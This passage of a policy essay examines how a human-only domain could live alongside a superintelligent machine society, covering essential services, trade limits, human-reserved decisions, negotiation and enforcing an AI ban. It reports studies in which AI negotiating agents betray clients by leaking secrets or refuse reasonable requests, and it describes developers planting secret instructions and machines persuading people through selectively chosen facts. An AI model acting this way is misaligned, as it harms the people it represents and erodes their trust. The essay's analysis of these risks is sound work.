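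A human domain would have to last much longer than a few months, so it could not rely on stockpiles. In a population of 10 million, about 50,000 people might have type 1 diabetes and would die without insulin. At 50 units a day each, they would need about 32 kilograms of pure insulin a year, which one small factory could make. But insulin keeps for only two or three years in a refrigerator, so the domain would need to keep the factory running, along with its suppliers of sterile glass, filters and chemicals. It would also need ammonia plants or far more farmland, because roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Clean water is simpler, because a town can use sand filters and chlorine, but the pumps usually need electricity.

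Hydroelectric power is a good example of a service that people could keep running. At Statkraft, Norway's state-owned power company, a dispatch centre supervises high-voltage switching. Under the rules in the company's *Switching Supervisor*, preapproved local staff can take over at their own plants if they repeatedly fail to reach the centre and communications have clearly broken down.

Suppose a group of plants that generates 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year wants to staff three such posts day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,650 of them, so the group needs 16 people. At $130,000 each, they cost about $2.1 million a year, or a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A small plant that needed the same staff to generate 20 million kilowatt-hours would pay about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could double the price of its electricity.

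The staff would also need spare parts. A large transformer costs millions of dollars and can take years to arrive, so if a domain could not make one, the plant would eventually fail, however well people ran it. In a short emergency, though, human operators can be effective. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored service within hours.

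People also lose skills that they rarely use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after doctors at four Polish centres began using AI assistance, the share of their unassisted colonoscopies that found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but a domain would be wise to make its doctors work unaided some of the time. If AI missed 2 percent of tumours and doctors missed 6 percent, a hospital that switched off the AI one day in ten would miss 2.4 percent. Some patients would die so that doctors could keep the skill, and their families might reasonably ask whether an emergency that required it would ever come.

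### What to let in

Few domains would want to refuse everything from outside, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about how much to let in. It uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether people design them or they emerge as companies adopt agents, and by their permeability, which is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other. If agents trade alongside people in existing markets, permeability is complete. Tomašev and colleagues think present trends lead to an unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, but they also say that a completely sealed one would be useless.

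They are writing about agents that mostly work for people, but permeability also matters for trade with a machine society that has its own goals. A domain could choose different limits for different imports:

| What crosses the boundary | Main danger | Possible limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | People forget how to make essentials | Keep some production at home | Higher prices |
| Money | A machine crash spreads to human savings | Cap investment in machine firms | Lower returns |
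| Information | People adopt designs they cannot check | Test each design before using it | Delay |
| Persuasion | Machines change what people want | Accept only answers to human questions | Officials gain power over what people read |

Suppose an imported medicine costs a tenth as much as one made at home. If the human domain makes a fifth of its supply, the average price is 28 percent of the domestic price. This is almost three times the price of importing everything, but people keep a working factory and most of the savings.

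Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving AI agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents does less damage outside. A human domain could also limit how much it invests in machine firms. If a pension fund holds 40 percent of its assets in machine firms and those firms lose half their value, the fund loses 20 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, it loses only 2.5 percent. But if machine firms normally grow by 10 percent a year and human ones by 5 percent, the fund would grow about 4.6-fold in 30 years with the limit, compared with 7.6-fold without it. The limit would therefore reduce people's losses in a crash but leave them with a smaller share of the world's wealth.

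Information can make people less dependent on a machine society. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* compares a single transfer of knowledge to giving someone a blueprint rather than building for them. If a machine society explained how to make a new antibiotic, people could keep making it after relations broke down. They would still need faithful interpreters, or tests of their own, to check whether the instructions were safe.

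Persuasion is the hardest import to limit because it can arrive inside true and useful information. A machine society could report accurately on a crop disease but select facts that make a land lease look attractive. A human domain could require the machine society to give everyone the same answer and bar it from collecting the personal data needed to tailor messages. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer could prove she had enough money for a purchase without revealing her whole budget.

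These limits would work only if most people kept to them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls permeability. If one town imported cheap machine-made medicine and resold it, the domain's own factory could close even if every other town refused to import it.

The domain would also have to share out scarce imports. People with more capable AI assistants tend to get better deals, which could make them richer and let them buy still better assistants. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider an auction based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount of agent currency and bids for resources such as computing time. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money. Equal budgets would reduce the advantage of people with better assistants but not remove it, because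 those assistants would still bid more skilfully.

### Which decisions to reserve for people

California has recently tried to reserve for humans the decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as work samples or witness interviews. The employer cannot use the system's output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it misleading.

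California's SB 947 gives employees a human reviewer and, if they ask, a description of the data the system used about them. It does not protect their jobs from automation. A companion law, SB 951, only requires employers to give more detail in notices of mass layoffs caused by automation, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 also leaves out gig workers, whom an earlier version covered, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Unions and employers can waive its rules in a collective agreement.

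The Act does not define "primarily", and a hurried reviewer could approve almost anything. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 50 are mistakes. If reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes, 40 people still lose their jobs unfairly, even though a human approved each dismissal. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $240, so the penalty alone deters an employer only if the chance of paying it is above 48 percent. Prosecutors can also seek other relief, so the law is a stronger deterrent than the penalty alone.

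Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A human domain could adopt the same principle, so that nominal review, such as signing off on a machine's recommendation, would not count as a human decision.

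Laws can also protect professional judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another California law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. ITPro reports that the state has banned lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI.

A human domain would have the most reason to reserve for people the decisions that are hard to undo, including the use of force, constitutional changes, treaties with machines and changes to the list of reserved decisions. It could require judges to write down a verdict and their reasons before seeing an AI's recommendation. Comparing the verdict with the recommendation would show whether judges still reached independent conclusions. Trials would take longer, and some defendants would suffer from human mistakes that an AI would have avoided.

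### Who would deal with the machine society?

The machine society could tempt human envoys with things only it could offer, such as a cure for a dying child. It could also deal with whichever humans would accept its terms. In 1835 the United States signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small Cherokee faction that had no authority from the Cherokee government. The Senate ratified it despite the objections of the elected chief, John Ross, and the army later forced the Cherokee off their land. A human domain could declare that no agreement was valid without a public vote, but this would work only if the machines respected the rule.

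AI delegates could negotiate faster than people, but they might not be loyal. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that each represented a client while talking to someone with different interests. In one case, the client is asking $15,000 for a car and wants to hide that she would accept $12,000. The model can fail her by revealing the lower figure, hinting that she is eager to sell, or giving in to an ultimatum. It can also fail by being so guarded that it refuses to summarise her own notes for her.

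Nine models harmed their clients' interests in fewer than one trial in five, but three did so in more than half, mainly by refusing reasonable requests. Li and Shi tried special instructions and additional training, but both methods still involved a trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much. Li has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate customers' bills. The trials deliberately put models under pressure, so the failure rates may not match those in everyday negotiations. A superintelligence would probably apply pressure much more skilfully.

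Other tests define loyalty more broadly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties from the law on human agents: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. It counts refusing to sign as a success when no acceptable agreement exists, which would matter for a domain that might do better with no deal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) also requires an agent to base its decisions on authorised evidence, even if the other side inserts misleading content.

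A delegate's developer may have interests of its own. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company could give an agent secret instructions that conflict with its client's, or train it to put the company's values first. A domain could reduce this danger by training its own delegates, if it had the chips and expertise and if its rules on AI allowed it.

Humans and machines could also set up a joint treaty body. The United States and Canada have used one for disputes over shared waters since the early twentieth century. Each country appoints three members of the International Joint Commission, who are supposed to act impartially instead of representing their governments. The commission has worked even though one country is much stronger than the other, but its Canadian members can understand the evidence as well as the American ones. Human members of a body shared with machines might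 depend on the machine members to explain every case. They might also avoid accusing the machine society of a breach, because they would lose their jobs and influence if the treaty collapsed.

The safest arrangement would probably combine several methods. AI delegates could explore possible terms, human envoys could negotiate within a published mandate, and citizens could vote on any lasting agreement. A treaty body could handle minor disputes about pollution or stray robots. Because votes would take months, the domain would also have to decide in advance what its envoys could agree to in an emergency.

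### How much variety to allow

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single way of life would be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people could form many kinds of community and leave any that no longer suited them. A community could be strict or even communist, although the framework itself was libertarian. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another, settle disputes between them and protect the right to leave.

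In a human domain, communities could choose different levels of technology. One might keep to the tools of 1950, another might use narrow AI in its hospitals, and a third might welcome people with brain implants. This would allow more choice than Tegmark's human-only zones. But a village of 2,000 people could not run its own insulin factory or train its own surgeons, so small communities would depend on larger ones, whose technology they might have rejected.

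A right to leave does little for people who have nowhere to go. The first person who wanted a brain implant might find no community that allowed it, and would have to move to the machine society or persuade others to start a new community. Returning could be even harder if the old community refused to admit anyone with an implant. If the most skilled people left for longer lives elsewhere, essential services could fail. A domain that needed its doctors and engineers might be tempted to stop people from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing about three million people to the West. The domain could instead pay those workers more, or require a year's notice so that it could train replacements.

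Children have not chosen their community, and Nozick recognised that they were a difficult case. They need to know what other ways of life exist, but their parents may want to keep that knowledge from them. When the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling early, Justice William Douglas objected that the court should hear from the children. Only one of the three children had testified that she shared her parents' opposition to further schooling. A domain could guarantee every child a general education and pay for a year in another community at 18. It could also require life-saving treatment for children, as courts already do when parents refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. Some communities would lose their young people and might eventually disappear, but they would have no right to preserve themselves by keeping children ignorant.

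A community that tried to build its own superintelligence would endanger people who had never joined it, and they might have nowhere safe to go. If there were 200 communities and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of building one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18 percent in a year and 86 percent in ten. A ban would therefore have to cover the whole domain. Nozick's framework could allow this, since he accepted that a state may prohibit some activities that put others at risk. He also thought the state should compensate people disadvantaged by such a prohibition, so a community that gave up a valuable research programme might have a claim to payment.

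### Could people enforce a ban on advanced AI without using it?

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could supervise a large agent economy by themselves. They propose automated overseers that watch transactions as they happen, other automated systems that can freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts for the most complex or serious cases. If a domain banned advanced AI but needed systems like these to enforce the ban, the officials who ran them would have an advantage over everyone else and would be well placed to break the ban.

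Inspectors could avoid this problem as long as advanced AI still took a great deal of hardware to build. The 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that roughly correspond to Aguirre's speed limit would use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. People could use electricity meters and a list of large buildings to find a facility of that size. If 10,000 buildings used enough power to be suspicious, 200 inspectors who each visited one building a day for 200 days a year could see every building four times a year.

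More efficient software would make the inspectors' work much harder. If a dangerous system needed only 100 chips, it would use about 70 kilowatts, no more than a small supermarket. The same inspectors would then have 500,000 buildings with that level of power use to check, and would reach each one about once in twelve years. The domain could hire more people, reward informants or control the sale of chips. It could also use narrow AI to look for unusual patterns of electricity use, since a program that only reads meters is much less dangerous than the systems it would help find.

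But residents could use advanced AI without keeping any chips at home if they could connect to a machine society by radio. Many Iranians use smuggled satellite terminals although their government forbids them, and a machine society could probably design something easier to hide. The domain could search homes and jam signals, but this would interfere with its citizens far more than most would accept. A treaty in which the machine society agreed to refuse such connections would be better. It would make the ban much easier to enforce, but only for as long as the machines chose to honour it.
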